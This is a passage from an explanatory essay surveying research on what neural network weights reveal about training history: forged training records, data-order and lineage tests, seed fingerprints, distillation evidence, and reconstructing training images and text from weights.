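The choice of chip also affects the replay error. For LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic, the error was about 10⁻⁸ when replaying on the same chip and about 10⁻⁷ when moving between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. In deterministic mode, the error was exactly zero on the same chip, as Baluta and colleagues would expect, but about 10⁻⁶ between the two chips, larger than with the mode off.

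### Forged batches against honest noise

Suliman and colleagues then applied the published forging methods to the same records. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged updates missed the logged weights by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. This held for every network they tried, in both 32-bit and float16 arithmetic. In bfloat16 the factor fell to about 100, mainly because the honest errors were much larger.

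The forged error of 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet is smaller than this, but still about 100 times the honest error on a single chip at the same batch size. Larger batches can't easily close this gap. The typical difference between two random batches shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so reducing it by a factor of 100 would take batches of 10 million images. Thudi and colleagues thought their measured errors fell faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size. Even at that rate, it would take batches of 100,000 images, and MNIST has only 60,000.

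The picture is less clear when only one example in a batch has to go, because everything else in the batch can stay. Replacing the example z with z′ changes the updated weights by

(η/b) × ‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(w, z′)‖.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 2,000, replacing one example changes the update by 0.000005 times the difference between the two examples' gradients. The change falls within an honest error of 10⁻⁸ only if the gradients differ by less than 0.002. This is possible when the network already predicts both examples well, since their gradients are then close to zero. Consistent with this, Suliman and colleagues found that the forged error rose and fell with the network's loss on the example. They saw no correlation with how closely the images resembled one another. In 32-bit and float16 arithmetic, forged errors for single examples ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times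 the honest error. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, some were no larger than the honest error and others were about ten times larger.

Training usually uses each example once per pass through the data, so a forger who removes an example from the record must replace it in every pass. Early in training, when the network predicts most examples badly, gradients are large and close substitutes are hard to find. Suliman and colleagues therefore conclude that existing forgeries do not fool a checker who has measured the honest error carefully. I think this conclusion is well supported for whole batches, but for single examples in bfloat16 it depends on the steps where the substitute's gradient happens to be a poor match.

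The error in an honest replay is hard to measure accurately. Suliman and colleagues describe a checker with an RTX 4090 who sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ when replaying LeNet and sets that as the limit. If an honest developer trained on a V100, the replay may be off by as much as 10⁻⁶, and the checker will wrongly reject the record. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ avoids this mistake but makes forgery easier, because the checker then accepts errors 100 times larger than its own chip produces. Software that makes training repeat bit for bit on different chips, such as that of Donaghy and colleagues, would solve this problem for developers who use it from the start. Other researchers still plan for approximate forgeries. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a cryptographic system for proving deletions that includes defences against two published forgery methods.

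### Perfect matches with valid data

A perfect forgery would pass at any tolerance, so it matters whether one exists. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected classifier, no two single examples produce the same gradient. They also prove that a batch shares its gradient with infinitely many other batches if db > d₁(d + b), where d is the input dimension, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of units in the first layer. For a batch of 32 digit images, this condition holds with 8 units in the first layer but not with 100.

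Rearranging the inequality shows when a larger batch would help. If the first layer has fewer units than the example has inputs, it becomes

b > d₁d / (d − d₁),

so with 784 inputs and 100 units, any batch of at least 115 images is large enough. If the first layer has as many units as there are inputs, or more, the inequality fails for every batch size. This is the case for the fully connected network in the table above, which has 14 inputs and 100 units. A perfect match may still exist there.

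Suliman and colleagues prove that, for single-layer classifiers, alternative batches exist whenever the batch size exceeds the rank of the gradient. The rank is the number of independent columns when the gradient is written as a table with one column per class. The columns always add up to zero, so with ten classes the rank is at most nine, and a batch of ten is enough. The alternative batches can have different labels from the original.

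Suliman and colleagues constructed such batches for MNIST and for colour photographs. The updates matched to within about 10⁻⁷, around 100,000 times closer than with existing forging methods. But these images may again have invalid pixel values, and in the single-layer case the labels may be invalid too, so a checker could reject a record that contains them.

Suliman and colleagues looked for different batches of valid images that produce exactly the same gradient. They used toy cases with four pixels, three classes and two to six permitted values per pixel, and tested a single-layer classifier and a network with ten hidden units. In each case they compared one batch's gradient with that of every other possible batch, up to about 7.6 million of them, and found no match. Some of the batches tested on the single-layer classifier had three or more examples. For these, infinitely many other batches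 with real-valued pixels would produce the same gradient, but none of them used only permitted values. This is only weak evidence about real images, which have far more pixels and permitted values.

The counting argument from the previous section leads to a different answer for large batches. A LeNet gradient in 32-bit arithmetic takes 61,706 × 32 ≈ 2 million bits. Specifying 1,000 images of 784 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, takes about 6.3 million bits. There are far more possible batches than possible gradients, so almost every batch must have the same computed gradient as some other batch. A batch of 32 images takes only about 200,000 bits, so the argument does not show that any two batches of that size share a gradient. Even for large batches, nearly all the possible batches counted are random static, so the count does not establish whether batches of real digits share gradients.

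### How rare forgeries are

Dixit and colleagues measure how much of the space of possible examples could replace a given example. They count an example as a replacement if its gradient lies within ε of the original's. In the one-weight model at w = 0, the examples (x, y) with a gradient of −2 are those on the curve xy = 2. The curve has no area, so a randomly chosen example has zero probability of being on it. If the model also has a bias, only the original example has the same gradient. Dixit and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen example also has zero probability of matching the gradient exactly in linear regression with many inputs.

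With a tolerance above zero, the curve thickens into a band. For smooth losses that meet certain conditions, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume of the set is at most

C × ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of inputs per example, C is a constant that does not depend on ε, and r is the largest number of directions in which changing an example barely affects its gradient. When d is much larger than r, the volume falls extremely fast as ε shrinks. They derive similar bounds on the probability of drawing a replacement at random from a smooth distribution.

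To test this theorem with actual numbers, we can assume 784 inputs, set r to zero, and set to 1 the two constants that describe how the gradient responds to changes in the example. The bound on the replacements' share of the space then drops below 1 only when ε is under about 0.000075. At half that value, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient error of 0.000075 becomes a weight error of slightly less than 10⁻⁶. On these assumptions, the theorem is very informative for errors the size of 32-bit noise and gives no information for errors the size of bfloat16 noise. The constants for a real network may be quite different, and Dixit and colleagues say that r can be hard to control.

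They argue that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. The small volume does not quite establish this, because a near-copy of the original example, such as the same photograph with one pixel slightly brighter, also has nearly the same gradient and looks ordinary. Rare replacements therefore need not be unusual, although swapping in a near-copy would conceal little about what the model learned from.

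The bounds also loosen as batches grow. In a batch of b examples, each example's contribution to the average is divided by b, so replacing one has less effect as b increases. Dixit and colleagues note that in the limit any replacement would work. This agrees with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues and with the measurements on single examples. Dixit and colleagues analyze one step at a time and leave open what happens when a forger introduces an error at one step and corrects it later.

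### Language models

Thudi and colleagues left language models to future work. The largest transformer that Suliman and colleagues tested has 657,758 weights and classifies film reviews as positive or negative. OPEN-1B, the small language model mentioned at the start, has about 2,400 times as many weights. Dixit and colleagues hope to extend their theory to large language models, but they analyse only one-layer networks in detail.

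It is hard to predict how the results would change with scale. Developers typically train language models in 16-bit formats with large batches, the conditions in which replacing a single example came closest to honest noise. But text consists of separate tokens, so nobody can adjust it by tiny amounts the way the proofs adjust pixels. Larger networks also have longer gradients, so a substitute has to match more entries. Suliman and colleagues add that recomputing every step may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data, in which case a checker could not compare all the errors anyway.

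All of these studies keep the original checkpoints and change only the data between them. Finding a second run with different checkpoints that ends at the same weights would test more directly whether weights determine their history. Suliman and colleagues describe whether this is possible as an open question for runs made of ordinary training steps, with gradients that are not close to zero. They cite earlier attempts to train a network from random starting values to chosen final weights by selecting the order of its batches, but these attempts were unlikely to succeed.

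## What traces of data order and parent models survive in the weights?

Research on forging examines whether a false history could account for a model's weights, while other experiments measure how much of the true history an investigator can confirm. In these experiments, researchers usually start with a candidate, such as a logged order of the training data, a suspected parent model or a claimed random seed, and look for a trace of it in the finished model. They often find one, and the probability of such a trace appearing by chance can be far below one in a million.

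### Testing a known order

In the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, Alice checks whether Bob's model derives from hers by comparing its probabilities with the order of her training data. The test works because a passage's effect on a language model fades during later training without disappearing, and at the end of a run the effects of the most recent passages have had the least time to fade. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), an essay by one of the test's co-authors, describes an experiment in which another co-author, Jing Huang, inserted a single passage into the training of OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion weights. The model's loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps. By step 200, after training on other text, it had risen to between 2.50 and 2.55. Without the insertion, the loss stayed near 2.75 throughout.

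Earlier evidence from Pythia, another family of openly documented models, had pointed the other way. Its developers found that the passages the models could recite were spread evenly over the training run. Potts thinks their test hid the effect because it counted only word-for-word recitation, and a small rise in a passage's probability is rarely enough to make a model recite it.

Alice first ranks a sample of her training examples twice, once by their place in the training run and once by the probability that Bob's model gives them. She then computes the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For unrelated models, the correlation over n examples has a standard deviation of about 1/√n around zero. A correlation of 0.01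 over 10,000 examples is therefore one standard deviation above zero, and chance alone produces a result at least that high about 16% of the time. Over a million examples, the same correlation is ten standard deviations above zero, and the probability of getting a result at least that high by chance is below 10⁻²³.

This probability is called the p-value. Because Alice shuffled her data at random, it is exact, whatever data or methods Bob used.

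Alice can get much stronger evidence from the same number of examples by allowing for how predictable each text is. Almost any model gives a nursery rhyme a high probability, wherever the rhyme came in the training order. She therefore divides the probability from Bob's model by the probability from a reference model unconnected with her run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using 20 million tokens of its training data. The p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size that had trained on nearly the same text in a different order. With Llama 3 8B, a less similar model from Meta, as the reference, the p-value was 0.008.

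### How well the order test works

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. Their abstract reports p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, but their detailed results contain seven exceptions. Three are OLMo derivatives with p-values between 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence. The other four derive from Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights. One has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the other three have p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, so the test essentially failed on those three.

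Fine-tuning had badly damaged those three models. Their loss on the kind of text used in the original training was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. A loss of 3 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 4.5 means about 1%. Bob can escape this test, but these three cases suggest that he may have to destroy much of the usefulness of Alice's model to do so.

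Further training on ordinary data does not quickly erase the trace. The order of the first 70,000 steps of a Pythia run was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Models that go through their data several times, with a new shuffle each time, retain traces of several of these orders. For one OLMo model, the order of the first pass was detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to get the p-value below 10⁻⁴.

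The test also revealed an apparent error in a published training history. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed. Its probabilities showed no correlation with the documented order of that version (p = 0.91) but a very clear one with the documented order of the original version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). This suggests it was actually trained on the original. Researchers had been using this model to study how training unfolds.

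Recovering an unknown order is much harder. Suppose the correlation between the ranking of examples by probability and their order in training is 0.1, the top of the range Kuditipudi and colleagues found. If we treat the two rankings as roughly bell-shaped variables, an example's probability supplies about 0.007 bits of information about its place in the run. Identifying the full order took about 29 bits per example in the earlier 15-trillion-token illustration. Alice can combine millions of these faint signals into overwhelming evidence for an order she already has, but they leave an outsider with almost no idea where any one passage came in the run.

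Alice can also test Bob's model without knowing its exact probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated each probability from a single sampled word and obtained a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model. If Alice has only text Bob generated, she can repeat the last part of her training run on reshuffled data and check whether the text fits her original model unusually well. In experiments with a tiny model, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. Alice can also count the phrases that Bob's text shares with each part of her data, which requires no retraining but needed several hundred thousand tokens.

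### Telling old knowledge from new

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for traces of data order inside a model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless string so that the model could not draw on its earlier training. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. Then they gave the model a new kind of question about each person and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before answering.

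When projected onto a suitable plane, the average activations for the six groups fell along a straight line in the order of training. The activations for individual people overlapped much more, but a simple classifier could still tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This included people the classifier had not seen before.

In a separate experiment with only two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to name the stage in which it had learned about a person. The model was right for 79.8% of the people left out of this extra fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers found no sign that models use this information without such fine-tuning.

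The activations mainly reflect how recently the model saw a group. Retraining the model on an early group moved that group to the recent end of the line and sometimes reversed the order of its neighbours. Training on a group for longer also made it look more recent, so an investigator could mistake a heavily used dataset for a late one. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed, the classifier's accuracy in separating the first group from the last fell to about 63%, so some trace of the order remained. This persistence is also relevant to claims that a model has unlearned data.

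The evidence of when a model was trained on an individual example is much weaker. When each person appeared in both training stages but with different questions, classifiers identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. The weights seem to hold more information about when the model was trained on a subject than about when it was trained on a particular sentence.

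Training such a classifier requires some subjects whose order is already known, but perhaps not many. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction from the fifth group to the sixth also put all the earlier groups in the right order. An investigator could therefore fine-tune a published model in two stages, find the direction that separates them, and use it to order older material. This would come much closer to recovering an unknown training history than Alice's test does. But the researchers did not try it on the original training data, and all their experiments used fine-tuning on fairly artificial facts with models of at most 8 billion weights.

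### Matching the hidden units

A parent model leaves a much stronger trace than data order does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models were trained from separate random initializations.

Random initialization treats every position in a layer alike, so unit 7 of one model is no more likely to resemble unit 7 of an unrelated model than its unit 12, even if both models train on the same data. But a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's numbering of units. The test compares the incoming weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other and finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. It then measures how closely this pairing follows the original numbering.

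If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. With ten units, the probability that a random shuffle puts every unit in its original place is 1 in 3,628,800, and real layers have thousands of units. Zhu and colleagues turn the agreement into an exact p-value for each layer and combine the results across layers. The p-values are exact as long as one of the two models was initialized and trained in ways that treat all units alike, as standard methods do. The other model can have been trained in any way, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting whoever trained it.

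Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 published models that share the design of Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training. In a separate check, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

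Similar training alone did not make unrelated models test as related. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data orders. After 18 billion tokens, the exact tests gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.82, which is consistent with chance.

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also examines weights directly, and reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, using a computation that takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. However, 90 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, because a test with that rate would still make no errors on 90 independent pairs about 6% of the time. An exact p-value avoids this problem because its false-alarm rate is derived mathematically, not estimated from a sample of pairs.

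### When the owner disguises the model

The simplest way to hide a model's parent is to renumber the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model behaves exactly as before, but its units no longer pair with the parent's units in the original order, so the first test detects no link to the parent.

Zhu and colleagues address this with a second test, which relies on a feature of most recent language models. Each hidden unit multiplies two signals, one of which gates the other, and each signal has its own incoming weights. Anyone who renumbers the gates presumably has to renumber the other signals in the same way, or the wrong signals get multiplied and the output changes. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once by how their gates respond to a set of inputs and once by how their other signals respond. Both pairings should reveal the same renumbering if one model descends from the other,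 but they should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

This test makes no assumptions about how either model was trained, and it can compare models of different sizes and designs, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues can't prove how often it will wrongly link unrelated models, and they only conjecture that an owner has to renumber both signals together. They also can't list every change to the weights that preserves the output, so some other disguise might fool the test. On 141 unrelated pairs, the results were distributed roughly as true p-values would be, and on related pairs they were almost zero.

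The test also worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced one layer of a Llama 2 fine-tune with a new layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers and detected the relationship every time. They call this a "strong-ish" adversary, which seems fair. Rebuilding every layer at once would take an owner much more effort, and the experiment does not establish whether the test would still work in that case.

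When the test works, it can recover quite detailed history. Meta had said it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's layers had probably supplied each layer of the smaller ones. They also found that the 8,192 hidden units kept in the first layer of the 3-billion-weight version were spread across the original 14,336.

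Neither test shows which model was derived from the other. A parent and child count as related, and so do two models that different developers fine-tuned from the same ancestor. Working out the direction of descent requires other evidence, such as the models' release dates.

### The random starting point

A model with no parent starts training from random values set by a seed. Weights that the data never updates preserve those values almost directly, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed. It is less obvious that the seed would leave a trace in weights that training changed billions of times.

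Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that language models strongly favor certain tokens before training. They fed random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and recorded its top prediction for each. With one seed, the model predicted the same token for 6.35% of the sequences, and with another seed it predicted a different token for 10.2% of them. If the predictions were spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would be predicted about 0.002% of the time.

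The network's design causes this. Its units respond more strongly to positive signals than to negative ones, which pushes the internal representations of all inputs in a shared direction. The attention layers average information across a sequence, which cancels out much of what differs between inputs and leaves the shared part. The random starting weights determine the shared direction, which in turn determines the favourite tokens.

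Training hides most, but not all, of these traces. To look for what remains, Li and colleagues feed the same random inputs to two models and select the positions in the last hidden layer that have unusually high average values in both. They then measure how the two models' values at those positions correlate across inputs, and compare the results with correlations from random noise, which stands in for a pair of unrelated models.

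Li and colleagues tried this on 12-layer models trained from scratch on about 10 billion tokens. For each of four seeds, the trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Models from different seeds did not match at the 0.01 threshold, even though all four had trained on the same data in the same order. The lowest p-value among these mismatches was 0.035, so the separation was not always wide. When they trained one of the models further on computer code, its seed could still be detected, but four existing methods of tracing lineage failed to recognise the new model as a descendant.

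For larger models, their experiments start from a finished Llama 2 7B rather than random weights. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ after 370 million tokens of fine-tuning, but 0.002 after the 500 billion tokens that produced CodeLlama. This suggests that long training weakens the trace. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026), a conference paper on the same method, reports that the method also remains effective over large-scale pretraining runs.

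The training seed can even affect the text a model writes. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell which model had produced a given text, in some cases when only the seed differed.

### Why the tests do not make histories unique

These results are compatible with the proofs that many histories lead to the same weights, because each test compares one candidate with chance. A tiny p-value means that an unrelated model would almost never match the candidate this well. It doesn't show how many other candidates would match just as well.

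The order test establishes that Bob's model depends on Alice's run, but not that every entry in her log is correct. Swapping two examples within a batch doesn't change the weights in exact arithmetic, so no test on the weights could detect it. If Alice swaps two examples from distant batches in her list without retraining, the correlation over a million examples hardly changes, and the false list gets practically the same p-value as the true one.

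The test also doesn't protect Bob from a dishonest Alice. She could take his finished model, sort a pile of text by the probability the model gives it, and present the sorted list as her training order, which would produce a perfect correlation. The p-value is exact only if the order came from a random shuffle independent of Bob's model, so Bob needs some assurance that Alice didn't choose the order afterwards.

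The strength of the evidence also depends on how many candidates are tested. An investigator who has one claimed seed can generate the starting weights and test them. If the seed is unknown and could be any of the 4.3 billion values that fit in 32 bits, about 43 million wrong seeds would pass by chance at a threshold of 0.01. The best p-value that Li and colleagues obtained for a seed was 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and about two wrong seeds would be expected to reach even that, if we take the p-values at face value. Many of the order and lineage tests have p-values small enough to remain significant after a search of this size, but no p-value would be small enough for a search through all possible orders of a large dataset.

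The fact that different histories can produce the same weights matters much less when only a few histories are plausible. In the one-weight model, knowing that the targets were 1 and 3 was enough to tell which came first. Likewise, the mislabelled Pythia model's data order could be identified because only two orders were documented, although a vast number of undocumented orders would fit its weights equally well.

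### Distillation

A model can also learn from another without inheriting any of its weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is then part of the student's training history as a source of data, not as a parent. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student and its teacher as independent if they started from separate random weights.

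A model can inherit its weights from one company's model and learn its behavior from another's. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own much larger model, R1. The Llama-based models inherit their weights from Meta's Llama, but much of their reasoning style may come from R1. A test for inherited weights would link them to Llama but not to R1.

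The obvious alternative is to compare what the two models say, but output similarity has many causes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared the 20 tokens that each model favoured most near its final layer. They measured the share of tokens that two models had in common, and subtracted the overlap to be expected from vocabulary alone:

| Relationship between the two models | Average overlap after correction |
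|---|---|
| Same training data, separate starting weights | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.33 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

The first two averages each come from only three pairs, but they are nearly equal, so a high overlap can't distinguish inherited weights from shared data. Wu and colleagues found similarly high overlaps between models that different organisations had trained on the same public dataset, even when the models had quite different designs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same problem with an earlier output-based test, which rated two independently trained Pythia models as more alike than one of them and its fine-tuned descendant.

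Wu and colleagues could still use the overlaps to narrow down a student's parent. The true parent was among the two closest matches for all five DeepSeek students they examined, but it came first only once. The other top matches were close relatives. R1 was not among the candidates, so this experiment does not show whether the method could have found the teacher.

Output tests can also miss a real lineage. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, used sets of generated pictures to trace image generators back to their base models. They identified the right base for 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified or blended models, but for only 1 of 360 from models heavily fine-tuned to produce a particular style. For text, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could recognise the writing of distilled models and of different adaptations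 of a single base, but less reliably once they altered wording and surface style. Recognising which model wrote a text is also easier than recognising which teacher that model learned from.

American developers, including OpenAI, have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models. Comparing the Chinese and American models' weights could neither confirm nor refute this, because distillation does not require copying weights. Similar outputs would also be weak evidence, because the models may have learned from the same public text, and the web contains much writing by American chatbots that any developer could have collected without querying them.

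Records of who sent the teacher model which requests would be more direct evidence about these accusations. The teacher's developer can see which accounts sent millions of systematic requests, though these logs alone do not show that anyone trained on the answers.

In principle, the developer could partly close this gap using the same logic as Alice's shuffle. For each request from a suspicious account, it would generate two answers, send one at random and keep the other secret. A model that had never trained on the answers would assign the sent one a higher probability about half the time. A suspected student that did so in 5,300 of 10,000 pairs would be six standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about one in a billion. The result would tie the student to those answers but not to the account holder, who might have passed them on or posted them online. A student's developer could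 weaken the signal by rewriting the answers before training.

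## How much of the data can be recovered from the weights?

All the tests in the previous section start from a candidate. Without one, an investigator has to work backwards from the weights to the data. Researchers have done this with small image classifiers and recovered some of the training images almost exactly. With language models, they have mostly pursued less ambitious goals, either finding text that would train a similar model or estimating the rough proportions of the fine-tuning data.

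### Pictures from small classifiers

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained two networks on 500 small images each, one to distinguish animals from vehicles and the other to distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then tried to recover the images using only the trained networks.

Haim and colleagues' method uses the equation from the earlier discussion of merging examples, in which the weights approach a sum of gradients, one for each example on the margin, each scaled by a multiplier. The gradients depend on the images, so an investigator can look for images that make the sum match the weights. The search starts from 1,000 candidates filled with random noise, more than enough to cover the unknown number of real images. A program computes the sum for these candidates, measures its distance from the actual weights, and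 changes every pixel and multiplier slightly to reduce that distance. It also penalises negative multipliers and pixel values outside the valid range. Haim and colleagues ran 100 searches with different settings. Many candidates were still noise at the end, but dozens closely resembled training images, though they were slightly grainy.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that many datasets fit the same weights, because someone who can rule out most of those datasets can still learn a great deal from the weights. Similarly, infinitely many pairs of numbers have a product of 35, but if both are whole numbers above 1, they must be 5 and 7.

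In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted a reconstruction as good if it scored at least 0.4 on a standard measure of image similarity, on which identical images score 1. They recovered 40 good reconstructions from a network trained on 500 photographs in two classes, and 101 from one trained on 500 photographs in ten classes. They think the extra classes put more examples on the margin.

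Both studies picked out the successes by comparing the candidates with the true training images. An outsider doesn't have those images and would have to judge which of up to 100,000 candidates were genuine.

### What made the reconstructions possible

Haim and colleagues gave the first layer unusually small starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. They trained for a million passes through the data, until the network classified every training image correctly. The equation holds exactly only in the limit of endless training, and they suspect small starting weights bring a network close to that limit sooner. The recovered images were poorer with ordinary starting weights, even when the network trained on only 10 or 50 images. Training length mattered less, since 10,000 passes worked about as well as a million.

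Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay removes the need for small starting weights. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so when training settles and the total gradient reaches zero, the weights satisfy

κw + ℓ′₁∇Φ(w, x₁) + … + ℓ′ₙ∇Φ(w, xₙ) = 0.

Here κ is the strength of the decay, Φ is the network's output, and ℓ′ is the rate at which an example's loss changes with that output. Solving for the weights again gives a weighted sum of gradients, but this time training doesn't have to approach the limit of endless training. With weight decay, Buzaglo and colleagues also recovered images from a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition on which the original method had failed. Developers routinely use weight decay, so this condition is much less artificial than the tiny starting weights.

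The number of training images still severely limited recovery. With 10 images, a network with 100 units in each hidden layer was enough to recover all of them. With 500 images in two classes, even networks with 1,000 units per layer yielded at most 8%. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered some images from a network trained on 5,000, but at lower quality. *ImpMIA* (2025), which adapts the same equation to test whether given examples were in the training data, describes all these attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly simple networks.

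The method also depends on knowing the range of the pixel values. Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their search found the real images when other solutions might exist. Refael and colleagues proved that infinitely many other solutions do exist, and tested how much the starting point of the search matters. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere and started the candidates on spheres of various sizes. Every search matched the weights about equally well, but the further the starting sphere's size was from the true one, the further the recovered points were from the real data.

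They then repeated the original photograph experiment after adding a constant to every pixel in the training set. With a constant of 0.5, the search produced vague likenesses of a few images, and with a constant of 5, it failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the proofs about merging. Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their data by adding such a constant and keeping it secret, but they acknowledge that an attacker might infer the range from the model.

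### How many weights it takes

The equation sets one condition for each of the photograph classifier's weights, of which there are about 4.1 million. The unknowns are mostly pixel values, and a search with 1,000 candidates of 3,072 values each has about 3.1 million unknowns. Having more conditions than unknowns makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because some conditions may be redundant.

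Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, propose a general threshold for data recovery. An entire training set of n examples with d values each becomes recoverable when the number of trained weights is well above d × n. They first studied networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the second layer trains. For 100 photographs of 3,072 values each, the threshold is 307,200 weights. A network needs only about 100 trained weights to fit the labels of these photographs, but the reconstructions became accurate only above the threshold. At ten times the threshold, they looked the same as the originals.

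Recovery was also possible when every layer was trained, but the last layer alone had to have more weights than the threshold, and the investigator needed that layer's starting values. In one experiment, Iurada and colleagues recovered all 100 training photographs, each the size of a small icon, from a two-layer network whose last layer had four times the threshold number of weights. With ten outputs, this works out to 122,880 hidden units and about 380 million weights in total.

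Below the threshold, they suspect that nobody can recover the whole dataset, because the weights hold too few bits. This counting argument, given earlier, does not rule out recovering all the data from a small fine-tuning run or some of the examples from a large one.

Whether the data can be recovered depends on the network's design as well as its number of weights. Shen and colleagues analysed two-layer networks whose units raise the weighted sum of their inputs to a fixed power. If the units square the sum, the conditions that hold at the end of training determine only weighted totals of products of pairs of pixels, and many sets of images share those totals. If the units cube it, the conditions can determine the individual examples on the margin, but the proof requires at least d(d + 1)/2 units, where d is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit image, that is 307,720 units.

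An investigator who has the starting weights can subtract them from the final weights to isolate the changes made by training. In plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a combination of the inputs in the batch, so the total change is a combination of training inputs. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) uses these changes to find the part of the input space that the data occupies, and searches for training examples only there. It also proves that, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed random first layer, the best solution to the search problem contains a close match for every training example. The theorem assumes that the search finds the best solution, and nobody has proved that practical methods do.

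### Text that trains a similar model

A program can't adjust text by tiny amounts as it adjusts pixels. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore select existing text instead of generating it. They assume that the investigator has the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, as is the case for many published models. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method looks for public text that would move the base model the same way:

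1. For a classification task, the fine-tuned model labels every text in a large pool.
2. A program computes the gradient for each labelled text, using only the last layer to save time, and compresses it to 4,096 numbers.
3. The program picks texts one at a time, so that a training step on all the chosen texts together would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model.

Step 2 uses several points on the straight line between the two models because the best direction changes during training. Step 3 evaluates the texts together because those with the best individual scores tend to be near-duplicates. Choosing texts by these scores gave worse results than choosing at random.

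In their main test, Morris and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to sort news articles from the AG News collection into four topics. They selected 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the true data. When the task was to sort factual articles into 14 categories, the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

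They also tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on MSMARCO, a collection of web documents. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the selected text gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the true data.

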